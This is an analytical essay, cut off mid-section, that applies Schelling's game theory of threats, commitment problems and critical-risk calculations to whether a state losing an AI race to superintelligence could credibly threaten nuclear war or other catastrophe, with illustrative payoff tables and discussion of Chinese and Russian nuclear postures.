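# The Credibility of Catastrophic Threats by States Losing an AI Race

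## What makes a threat credible, and what a trailing state can threaten

A catastrophic threat is a threat to do something that would cause vast harm to the state making the threat as well as to its target. Such threats became central to world politics with nuclear weapons. The United States promised to answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe with a war that would probably have destroyed American cities too, and both allies and enemies wondered whether it would keep that promise. Artificial intelligence (AI) may raise the same question, because a state losing a race to build far more capable AI could threaten nuclear war or some other disaster unless its rival slows down. The rival would have to decide whether to believe the threat. If it dismisses a real threat, it may bring on the disaster, but if it yields to an empty one, it gives up a great deal for nothing.

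### The race and the threats

The main contenders are the United States and China. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, with roughly seven times the computing capacity. That lead may not last. The China scholar Samm Sacks, quoted in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), calls the gap "narrow and fragile". It is also unclear whether both governments think they are in the same race. A US commission urged Congress in 2024 to fund a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but China does not yet appear bent on racing to the most advanced AI, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

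The leading state is the one ahead in the AI race, and the trailing state is the nuclear-armed or otherwise dangerous state behind it. The United States currently leads and China trails, though the roles could change. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia could also be the trailing state, and might have more reason than China to attack a rival's AI programme because it has no other way to compete.

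The contenders might reach superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A small lead could grow quickly along the way, because AI systems that do AI research help build their own successors. If the lead became so large that no rival could resist the leading state, that state would have a decisive strategic advantage. The size of the lead is what matters because, as Delaney points out, a state does not win anything just by reaching superintelligence a week before its rival.

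Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact from a "strategic monopoly", which would also upend the nuclear balance. A nuclear-armed state that is losing the race could still threaten its rival with nuclear weapons in the first case, but may be unable to under a strategic monopoly. That possibility gives it a reason to make its threats early.

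A trailing state stands to lose its second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much this ability is worth. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, even without a great-power ally. Fearon doubts that AI will undo this kind of protection. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers the possibility that superintelligence would make an adversary's retaliatory forces vulnerable. It also points out that if deterrence still works after one side has superintelligence, that side does not have a decisive military advantage.

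A short calculation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why a second strike makes waiting safe. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V. With probability 1 − π it fails and the attacker suffers damage D. Striking costs I either way. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, which gives V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

As the victim's retaliation becomes more certain, π falls towards zero and the prize needed to justify an attack grows without limit. Neither side has to fear the other much, so both can refrain from attacking. According to the paper, the AI race has no equivalent. A state that holds back does not reduce the chance that its rival will cause a catastrophe, and the rival faces no automatic punishment for going ahead. A catastrophic threat from a trailing state can be understood as an attempt to supply that missing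 punishment.

Three such threats need judging. One is nuclear use, on any scale from a limited strike to general war. Another is to race without safety precautions, accepting a higher chance that people lose control of the resulting AI altogether. The last is to wreck something that everyone uses. Taiwan's chip factories are an obvious candidate, since a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there. (Threats to sabotage the rival's AI programme itself, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, are a separate matter, because the harm would fall first on the target.)

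### Reasoning backwards from defiance

All three threats share a weakness that the economist Schelling (1960) described in *The Strategy of Conflict*. The state that makes the threat has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the rival acts. Beforehand it would rather avoid the harm, and afterwards the harm would not undo what the rival has done. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, makes the point by contrasting threats, which burden their maker when they fail, with promises, which do so when they succeed.

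The test of a threat is therefore what the trailing state would do if the leading state heard it and kept racing. Some invented values make this reasoning easier to follow.

| Outcome | Worth to the trailing state | Worth to the leading state |
|---|---|---|
| The leading state wins the race | 0 | 100 |
| The two sides reach a settlement | 60 | 70 |
| Catastrophe | −200 | −1000 |

Once defied, the trailing state would accept the loss, worth 0 to it, rather than carry out the threat, worth −200. The leading state can work this out in advance, so the plain threat is not credible, and the leading state races on for 100 instead of settling for 70.

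The trailing state would still be tempted to make the threat. If the leading state believed the threat, it would compare 70 with −1000 and settle, and the trailing state would get 60 without harming anyone.

Threatening a worse disaster does not make the threat more credible. Changing the leading state's payoff from −1000 to −10,000 leaves the result the same, because the trailing state does not consider the leading state's losses in its last decision. A worse disaster would probably also lower the trailing state's own payoff below −200, making the threat even harder to believe. Schelling allows that no threat is too large to work as a deterrent, provided that its size does not interfere with its credibility, which is most of the difficulty here. He also rejects the idea that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. In the table, the threat would hurt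 the leading state more, but it is still not credible.

The same method can also show that a threat is credible. In a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis that Slantchev uses for teaching, the United States blockades Cuba and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. If it does, the United States can fight or give way. The American threat to fight is credible because the United States moves last and would rather fight than give way to a direct challenge. The Soviets foresee this and turn back.

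The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured such values for a real government. For a plain threat of certain catastrophe, their sizes hardly matter, because any values that rank catastrophe below losing for the trailing state lead to the same conclusion. Sizes begin to matter when a state threatens only a chance of catastrophe. The values can't be compared across columns because each column records one government's preferences on its own scale, so the table doesn't show that catastrophe is five times worse for the leading state.

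The leading state cannot observe its rival's payoffs directly and has to infer them. Introspection is a poor guide. Schelling remarks that the father of a kidnapped boy will not get far by asking what ransom he would settle for if he were the kidnapper. The rival's statements help less than actions that require sacrifice, because anyone can make a statement.

### Threats and warnings

Suppose that losing the race is worth −300 to the trailing state instead of 0, perhaps because its leaders expect to lose power and then their lives. The state now prefers catastrophe, at −200, to losing. If it makes the same threat as before, it is announcing something it already intends to do.

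Schelling calls a statement of this second kind a warning. It tells the listener what the speaker already has an interest in doing. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would have every reason to call them. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and he has to convince the trespasser that he would do so even against his own interests.

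*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, offers the national border as a rough guide to which threats are credible. People generally believe that a country will defend its own soil, so Churchill did not have to prove that the British would fight on the beaches. Promises to defend other countries need much more support, and Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would really defend France. An AI ultimatum is hard to place in either category. The trailing regime may think its survival is in question, which makes its threat similar to home defence. But it is objecting to a training run in someone else's data centre, which crosses no border and kills nobody.

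Rendall and colleagues seem to give weight to both considerations. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they think either might *risk* nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. These positions are compatible because a government that would never choose catastrophe may still accept some chance of it. Much of the case for taking trailing states seriously depends on that difference.

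A government's wording does not show whether it has made a threat or a warning, because a bluffing state will phrase its threat to sound like a warning. A state that means what it says may also have trouble being believed. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might mistake a sincere one for a bluff. He suggests that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually. That may be right, but a bluffing state can also take the first few steps if they involve little risk or sacrifice.

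### Stopping a programme that is already running

A threat's credibility also depends on what it demands. Deterrence means threatening someone to prevent an act, while compellence, Schelling's term, means threatening someone to make them act or stop what they are already doing. If my car blocks the road, I can wait and leave the decision to collide to you. To make me move, you have to drive at me and let me see that you will be unable to stop.

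A demand that a rival halt its AI programme has elements of both deterrence and compellence. It asks the rival not to build something, as deterrence does, but the rival's laboratories are already at work. Schelling says that threatening someone into giving up an activity already under way has some of the character of compellence, and most of the difficulties he lists carry over to AI.

A deterrent threat can stand for decades, but a compellent one needs a deadline. Slantchev recalls Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, declaring during the Cuban crisis that he would wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over. Slantchev considers this very bad strategy, because the Soviets could use the wait to finish installing their missiles. A leading AI state would be in a similar position, since it could continue its research during talks.

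The trailing state would also have to make the next move, and it is hard to start a catastrophe on a small scale. Schelling notes that if someone holds up a large bomb and threatens to throw it unless you move, you have little reason to believe them until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to prevent the damage.

A demand that the leading state stop could mean a pause, a cap on computing power or the closure of certain projects. Delaney sees no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack, and expects that a leading state could add computing capacity gradually without ever giving its rival an occasion to attack. He concedes that vagueness can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, and it is probably more careful as a result.

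Compliance is also awkward because a leading state that shuts down a flagship programme under an ultimatum submits in public. It can't claim that it was not interested, as it could if it had never started the programme. It also needs assurance that complying will prevent the threatened harm and won't invite a second demand. The value of 70 in the table assumes that the settlement holds. A trailing state that kept racing while it demanded that its rival stop would be offering a settlement worth much less.

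Most specialists accept that compellence is harder than deterrence. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, report that both theoretical arguments and empirical studies support this view. They count only ten explicit or tacit nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to change the status quo, and about 30 percent of these succeeded. Ten cases are too few to establish a precise success rate, and they are not a random sample, because governments that expect to back down tend to do so before anyone makes a nuclear threat. Still, enough of the threats succeeded that a leading state should not assume they are always bluffs.

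A trailing state can make the same threatened punishment considerably more credible by choosing its demand well. "Stop your AI programme" is compellent, because it requires the rival to change what it is already doing. "Do not use AI to disable our nuclear forces" is much closer to ordinary deterrence, because it forbids something that has not happened yet and concerns the trailing state's own defences.

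### What an assessor has to find out

The threat in the worked example is empty because of particular assumptions, so judging a real threat means checking where the real case differs from them. If losing would be worse for the regime than the catastrophe, its threat is already a warning, because it would prefer to carry the threat out. If not, the threat could still be credible if the state can threaten to raise the risk of disaster without choosing disaster outright, if it has removed its own ability to back down, or if it seems irrational enough to act against its interests.

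After that, the answers depend on the threatened act. Sabotaging the rival's AI programme, racing without precautions and wrecking a shared resource would each harm the trailing state differently, and a government might well be willing to do one but not another. An assessor should then ask what states and regimes have done when they were losing, since few of them decided by formal calculation. Finally, the assessor should combine these uncertain judgments into an estimate of how likely the state is to carry out its threat.

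## How much the regime would lose by losing the race

In the worked example, the trailing state's threat was empty if losing was worth 0 to it and sincere if losing was worth −300. Which number is more realistic depends mainly on whether the winner could overthrow or dictate to the losing regime despite the regime's nuclear weapons. Specialists disagree about that, and the losing government would have to act before anyone knew the answer.

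### Why losing might be fatal

The fear begins with the possibility that a small initial lead in AI will compound. Partly for this reason, Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see some chance that the United States will acquire powerful AI well before other countries. Automated AI research would drive the compounding, and leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating such research, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

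A large lead in AI could become a military one. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets diversified their forces, and the Soviets would have been tempted to strike first. In reality, missiles improved gradually, so each side had time to protect its weapons. Automated military research might put one side years or decades ahead too quickly for the other to do the same.

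*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that a state able to disable every other nuclear arsenal could demand tribute or annex territory. Patell and Guest call the extreme case "trampling", which means using an AI advantage to undermine another country's survival. They are not at all sure that this will be technically possible, but they think a government that feared it might still accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

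The losing state would have little to fear if it could believe a promise from the winner to leave it alone, but a state that will soon be much stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and the standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that both sides lose something by fighting and there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer. He found two convincing answers. States may misjudge each other because each has reason to misrepresent its strength and resolve, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement. He used the second answer to explain preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

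Suppose two states share something that yields 100 a year for ten years. If they fought now, each would have an even chance of taking all of it, and each would lose 20 in the war. Fighting is therefore worth 480 to each side (half of 1,000, less 20), while sharing equally would give each 500, so both prefer to share. But suppose one of them will be unbeatable from the second year. It will then have no reason to keep giving the other state 50 a year, and the weaker state will have no way to force it to. Even if the rising state gave up all of the first year's 100 as compensation, the declining state would get only 100 by waiting, compared with 480 by fighting.

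Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism lies behind several commitment problems that Fearon had treated separately. The mechanism depends on how far and how fast power shifts. If the declining state's chance of victory fell by only five percentage points a year, war would be worth 385 to it at the start of the second year (45 percent of the remaining 900, less 20), so the rising state would have to leave it at least that much. The declining state could also get up to 100 in the first year, so it could get 485 by waiting. Peace can hold because this is slightly more than it would get by fighting now.

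*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. However, a war that costs 20 is small. If war cost the declining state more than 400, it would do better to wait and take its 100, even if its rival were about to become unbeatable. The commitment problem gives the trailing state good reason to distrust the winner's promises, but it doesn't by itself show that a nuclear war would be better than living with that distrust.

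Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make a promise of restraint believable, and find most of the usual methods weak. It could make a large sacrifice to signal good intentions, but an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice as readily as a restrained one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack. It could stake its reputation, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage may no longer care what others think. Leaders who sincerely intend restraint may change their minds or lose office. In principle, American developers could build AI systems that could not help dominate another country, but a rival would find it very hard to verify this, and even harder to rule out a secret project.

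Their conclusion is less gloomy than this list suggests, because a real adversary would have doubts. It might not be certain that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. Modest reassurance could then be enough to keep the adversary from doing anything desperate.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

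In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon makes perhaps the best case that losing the race would be survivable. He argues that a state without advanced AI remains dangerous to invade as long as it can destroy some of the attacker's cities, however good the attacker's drones are. The winner could change that only by destroying the loser's nuclear forces in a single attack or building a near-perfect defence against them.

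A disarming attack would have to eliminate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real target. Fearon does not see how any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys, or by choosing among its options at random so that even a cleverer adversary cannot predict its choice. Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely, since missiles are not the only way to deliver a nuclear weapon.

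Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, took a similar view in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would probably have failed. Lalwani wonders how an American president would react on hearing that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk American cities on a finding that nobody could test. Winter-Levy adds that governments know what nuclear war looks like but can only guess what would happen after a rival won the AI race. That ought to restrain the trailing state too, because carrying out a nuclear threat would mean accepting a known disaster to avoid an uncertain one.

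If these arguments are right, the loser would keep its territory and government but lose much else. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own soil, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and it would lose much of its ability to project force abroad. A Chinese defeat might look similar from Beijing, but *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a winning United States might also press for Taiwan's independence, and Chinese leaders might not regard that as a loss they could survive.

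One reply to Fearon is that his standard for a successful first strike is too strict. According to Winter-Levy, US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that believes this might accept a first strike that left its rival with a few weapons. Most academic specialists reject the idea, arguing that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. But the trailing state cannot be sure which view its rival's leaders hold.

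Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, offers another reply, arguing that disarming a rival has always been physically possible but prohibitively expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would pass to the defender, and the laggard could no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles. This is a serious answer to Fearon, who relies on the loser's ability to keep adopting countermeasures.

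Pimpale's example, however, requires a hundredfold cut in the cost of military hardware, and he expects AI to bring only about a tenfold cut by the mid-2030s. That would lower the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Even with cheaper hardware, the attacker could not test its plan.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* largely accepts that a first strike would be too uncertain to attempt, but argues that nuclear weapons only give a state more time, and that the value of this time depends on what the state can do with it. China could use its own AI industry to repair its deterrent, which would give it time for further repairs, so the essay argues that the United States probably could not disarm it. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. Its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete, and it might eventually collapse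 politically, as the Soviet Union did, without anyone attacking it. Smaller nuclear powers would be worse off still, because they have fewer warheads and depend more on outsiders.

This may be true, but slow decline is a different kind of loss from conquest. Fearon's favourite example, North Korea, has been poor and backward for decades, and the Kim family still rules it. A regime that expects to decline over twenty years also has little reason to choose catastrophe now.

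How quickly the danger would arrive is therefore central. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the trailing state adapts more slowly, because progress is explosive or its bureaucracy is sluggish, it will be vulnerable at times. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects adaptation to keep up. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to appear because people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. If so, no single moment would offer anyone absolute dominance.

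In the example of the two states sharing 100 a year, Mazarr's forecast corresponds to the version in which power shifts by five points a year and peace can hold. Automated research is the development most likely to prove that forecast wrong. Gradual change also has a drawback for the loser, because a careful winner could take one small concession after another, none of them worth a nuclear war, until the loser had little left to defend. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this strategy risky for the winner, because nobody can say in advance which demand a proud or frightened leader will refuse.

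On balance, a large and varied nuclear force such as Russia's would probably survive for at least some years, as would the force of a state with a strong AI industry, such as China. The case for survival is weaker for a small nuclear power's force.

### How sure of its fall the regime would have to be

A trailing regime would not know whether its own defeat would be the fatal kind. Suppose it values its fall at −300, a loss it survives at 0 and catastrophe at −200, and let q be its own estimate of the chance that losing would bring it down. Losing is then worth −300q on average, and the regime prefers catastrophe only if

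−300q < −200, which gives q > 2/3.

A regime that thought it had a 50% chance of falling if it lost the race would value losing at −150. It would be frightened but would still rather lose than carry out its threat.

The threshold depends on these values. If the regime's fall is worth −400, the threshold drops to 50 percent. If instead a loss that the regime survives is worth −50 rather than 0, because it would mean giving up allies and influence, the threshold drops to 60 percent. If the regime's leaders expect catastrophe to be at least as bad for them as falling from power, no probability is high enough. This last case may be the most realistic for a general nuclear war, which would probably destroy the regime.

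The two-thirds threshold is also hard to reach because the regime's fall depends on several things happening together. Patell and Guest describe three doubts: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the rival would then get one, and whether the rival would then use it to destroy the regime. If a regime put the chance of each step at 80 percent, given the steps before it, the chance of all three would be only 51 percent. Each would have to be about 87 percent to reach two thirds. A regime might reach the threshold another way, for instance if it expected economic failure to bring it down at home, but it would then need a reason to think a nuclear war would help.

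### Too early or too late

A state can bear to lose the race if its deterrent will survive, so a desperate threat from it is hard to believe. If the deterrent will not survive, the state has a believable motive for the threat, but it has to make the threat while its weapons still work, when it may not yet be sure that they will fail.

Suppose the regime puts its chance of falling at 20 percent in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, and that by the third year its forces can no longer retaliate reliably. In the first two years it prefers losing to catastrophe. In the third it prefers catastrophe, which it values at −200, to losing, which it values at −240, but it may be unable to cause one. Even if it foresaw all this in the second year, it would still prefer a 50 percent chance of falling to certain catastrophe. A threat of certain catastrophe that year would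 therefore be a bluff, even though the regime really did fear falling.

A desperate threat is sincere only if the regime becomes confident of its ruin before its weapons fail. Whether that happens depends partly on what the regime can see. Large projects such as missile shields and fleets of surveillance satellites take years and are visible from outside, so the trailing state can see its deterrent weakening and react in time. But Winter-Levy points out that improvements in how a state processes the intelligence it already collects could be nearly invisible. The trailing state might then lose its second strike without noticing, in which case it would never make the threat. It could also wrongly believe that its rival had made a breakthrough.

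A worried regime can also try to keep its weapons usable for longer. Pimpale expects states in this position to build more weapons and to rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. Goldstein and Salib mention systems that would retaliate automatically if the leadership were gone. Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear-armed states with less confidence in their second strike seem more likely to adopt AI in ways that make rapid escalation possible. All these measures raise the risk of accidental war. They are also evidence that the regime has begun to doubt its deterrent, since a government would hardly accept such dangers otherwise. The leading state therefore has reason to be sceptical if a trailing state says it faces extinction but has not changed its nuclear posture.

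### Rulers, regimes and populations

A ruler, his party and the country's citizens may stand to lose different amounts, though so far "the regime" has had a single set of values. A ruler can lose office while his party stays in power, a party can fall while the country carries on, and most citizens can expect to survive a change of government. The values below are invented, like the earlier ones, but the differences between the rows are plausible.

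| | A loss the regime survives | The regime falls | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler who expects to die with the regime | 0 | −300 | −200 |
| An official who could serve a new government | 0 | −60 | −400 |
| An ordinary citizen | 0 | −30 | −1000 |

Only the ruler could prefer catastrophe, and only if he thought he might survive it. Fearon makes a similar point about Kim Jong Un, who plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him. A leading state that judges the threat by its rival's national interest may therefore underestimate it. But a ruler needs other people to carry out a nuclear order, and some of them may share the official's values.

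A losing government can act recklessly when its ruler's interests differ from the country's. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed leaders who expect to lose office if a war goes badly. Such a leader has an incentive to fight on against poor odds. He keeps his position if the gamble succeeds and is hardly worse off if it fails, because the country bears the additional losses. The manager of an insolvent bank has the same incentive to make very risky loans with depositors' money.

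The effect can be strong. Suppose a ruler expects to die in either a defeat or a disaster, so both are worth −300 to him. He can take a gamble with a 10% chance of winning concessions worth 60 and a 90% chance of disaster. He takes it, because its expected value is −264 (0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 300), which is better than the −300 of defeat. If he expected to survive defeat comfortably and valued it at 0, he would refuse the gamble unless its chance of success were greater than five in six.

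*War and Punishment* (Goemans 2000) argues from the First World War that whether rulers expect defeat to ruin them depends on the kind of regime they lead. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only their office. Highly repressive rulers can often put down the opposition after a modest defeat and stay in power. Leaders of regimes in between, too repressive for people to forgive them and too weak to suppress everyone, may face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. They have little reason to prefer a small defeat to a large one, so they keep fighting for a chance of winning, even at the risk of a larger defeat.

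By this reasoning, the Chinese leadership should be able to survive a moderate setback in AI, because it has a formidable security apparatus. Losing a technological race is also less public than losing a war. No defeated army would come home, and a government that controls the news could describe second place as a success. The leadership would be more tempted to gamble if the winner demanded a visible humiliation.

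The theory also explains making a catastrophic threat better than it explains carrying one out. A gamble for resurrection must have some chance of success. Threatening disaster can be such a gamble, because the rival may give in. Carrying out the threat after the rival has refused usually isn't one, unless the ruler still expects the disaster to save him.

### What Beijing and Moscow seem to believe

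The trailing government acts on its own estimates, even if they are wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than the technology's actual progress. Outsiders learn about those beliefs mostly from published research and from what governments build.

Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. The evidence comes from a *New York Times* investigation published on 23 November 2026 and described in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for it. In one example, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut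 its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

This worry predates the current AI race. The Jamestown Foundation cites Chinese analyses from 2018 and 2019 arguing that precise conventional weapons and better tracking could endanger China's nuclear forces. But military researchers have a professional interest in describing threats, and their studies may not reflect what the leadership thinks.

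Fear for the missiles is also different from fear of losing a race to superintelligence. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and think the spread and use of AI matter as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans reach superintelligence first, expecting to make better use of it, and that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control what a private laboratory had built. A government that thinks this way would put q well below two thirds.

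China's expensive nuclear build-up also suggests that its government believes it can keep a second strike. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates the stockpile at about 620 warheads and describes additional missile submarines and a renewed role for bombers. China has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, according to the *Times*, and in July it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Liang (2026) reports that a white paper of November 2025 repeated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, although US intelligence says that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. A nuclear threat over an American AI programme would contradict that promise. China could abandon the promise, but that would be a noticeable step.

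The evidence on Russia is much thinner. Russian leaders have long worried about American missile defences, and Fearon thinks these worries contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to reach its target without passing through any missile shield. They have probably not worried less since January 2025, when President Trump announced an expanded American shield, the Golden Dome. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so Russia is free to respond by deploying more warheads. Russia responded to its earlier worries by developing new weapons over many years. If a rival's AI lead grew quickly, Russia might not have time to do that again, and without an AI industry of its own it would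 have few other ways to catch up.

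## Threats that raise the risk of disaster without choosing it

In the running example, a trailing state whose rival has defied it would rather lose the race (worth 0) than cause a catastrophe (worth −200). It might still accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a good chance of a settlement worth 60. Schelling called a threat to take such a risk "the threat that leaves something to chance". The state making the threat warns that disaster may follow if its rival carries on, and admits that it does not fully control whether disaster happens.

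### A chance in place of a decision

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates this kind of threat with two climbers roped together near a cliff edge. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the rope would pull both over. But one can walk down to where the ground slopes and the stones are loose, and stay there until the other gives way. He does not mean to fall, but the other climber knows he might slip. The threat depends on the loose ground, because with firm footing and a sharp edge, a steady climber could stand an inch from the drop without endangering or frightening anyone.

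In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, forces go on alert and each side worries that the other will strike first, so a false alarm or one officer's panic is more likely to start a war. Schelling argued that this danger can deter an aggressor even if nobody intends it as a threat. A limited war adds to the danger, since nobody can be certain that it will stay limited. He thought that deliberately raising the risk suited the side losing such a war, because it had little hope of winning by force alone.

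A threat of this kind also leaves room for mistakes. Suppose a state threatens certain war and its rival defies it, perhaps because the rival has gone too far to stop. The state must then fight or lose its credibility. If it had instead threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, it could carry out the threat and probably still avoid war. Avoiding war would not prove that the threat was empty, just as, Schelling points out, surviving a round of Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe.

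To create the risk, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that events will stay under control. It cannot just announce that it was 2 percent ready for war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. Suppose a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows. The companion will not believe him, but may pick up the oars if the man starts rocking the boat.

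This approach suits a demand to halt an AI programme that is already running. Compelling a rival often means hurting it until it complies. No sane government would start a certain catastrophe and then wait for an answer, but a government might start something that carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each week. A small risk works better than a large one, because a large one could cause the disaster before the rival had time to comply.

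### How much risk each side will bear

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, proposed a measure of how much risk a side will accept. Its critical risk is the highest chance of disaster at which it still prefers standing firm to giving in. Suppose that standing firm leads to disaster with probability p and otherwise to victory. The leading state values victory at 100, a settlement at 70 and catastrophe at −1000, so it stands firm if

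100(1 − p) − 1000p > 70, which gives p < 30/1100, or about 2.7 percent.

In general,

critical risk = (value of prevailing − value of giving in) / (value of prevailing − value of disaster).

The trailing state gets the settlement, worth 60, if it prevails, and 0 if it gives in and loses the race. Its critical risk is therefore 60/260, or about 23 percent. If the risk of disaster is between 2.7 and 23 percent, the trailing state will hold out and the leading state will give in.

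Critical risks are probabilities, so they can be meaningfully compared between the two governments, unlike the raw values. Multiplying all of a government's values by ten would not change its critical risk.

The size of the disaster also matters here, although it made no difference to a threat of certain catastrophe. If the leading state valued catastrophe at −10,000, its critical risk would fall to 0.3 percent. But if the trailing state's value for catastrophe also fell, from −200 to −2,000, its critical risk would drop from 23 percent to 2.9 percent, making it much less willing to risk disaster.

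These results depend on the leading state valuing a settlement almost as much as winning. If it instead values a settlement at −500, because it expects the trailing state to cheat, overtake it and then dictate terms, its critical risk rises to 600/1100, or 55 percent. The trailing state then has to give way first.

| | Prevailing | Giving in | Disaster | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state that trusts the settlement | 100 | 70 | −1000 | 2.7% |
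| Leading state that fears the settlement | 100 | −500 | −1000 | 55% |
| Trailing state that can survive losing | 60 | 0 | −200 | 23% |
| Trailing state that sees a 50% chance of its own fall | 60 | −150 | −200 | 81% |

The regime in the last row preferred losing to certain catastrophe, so its plain threat was a bluff. But it would accept an 81 percent risk of catastrophe to get a settlement, and would outlast even a leading state that feared the settlement. Fear of losing can therefore make a state very dangerous even when that fear is far too weak to make it choose certain catastrophe.

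A trailing state that wants to exploit the leading state's low critical risk should therefore ask for limits that apply to both sides. A one-sided demand would probably move the leading state from the first row of the table to the second.

The risk also accumulates over time. At 1 percent a week, a leading state with a critical risk of 2.7 percent would rather settle at once than hold out for three weeks, because the total risk would reach 3 percent. The trailing state with a critical risk of 23 percent would be willing to hold out for 26 weeks, and a leading state that feared the settlement could hold out for 78 weeks.

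The formula assumes that the other side gives in if disaster does not come first. A trailing state can't count on that. If it takes a step that carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival never yields, it has given up 20 (10 percent of 200) for nothing. Let r be the chance that the rival yields after both have survived the step. The step is worth taking only if

0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × 60r > 0, which gives r > 37 percent.

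A trailing state that can in principle tolerate a 23 percent risk of disaster may still refuse to run a 10 percent risk if it thinks its rival will not back down.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

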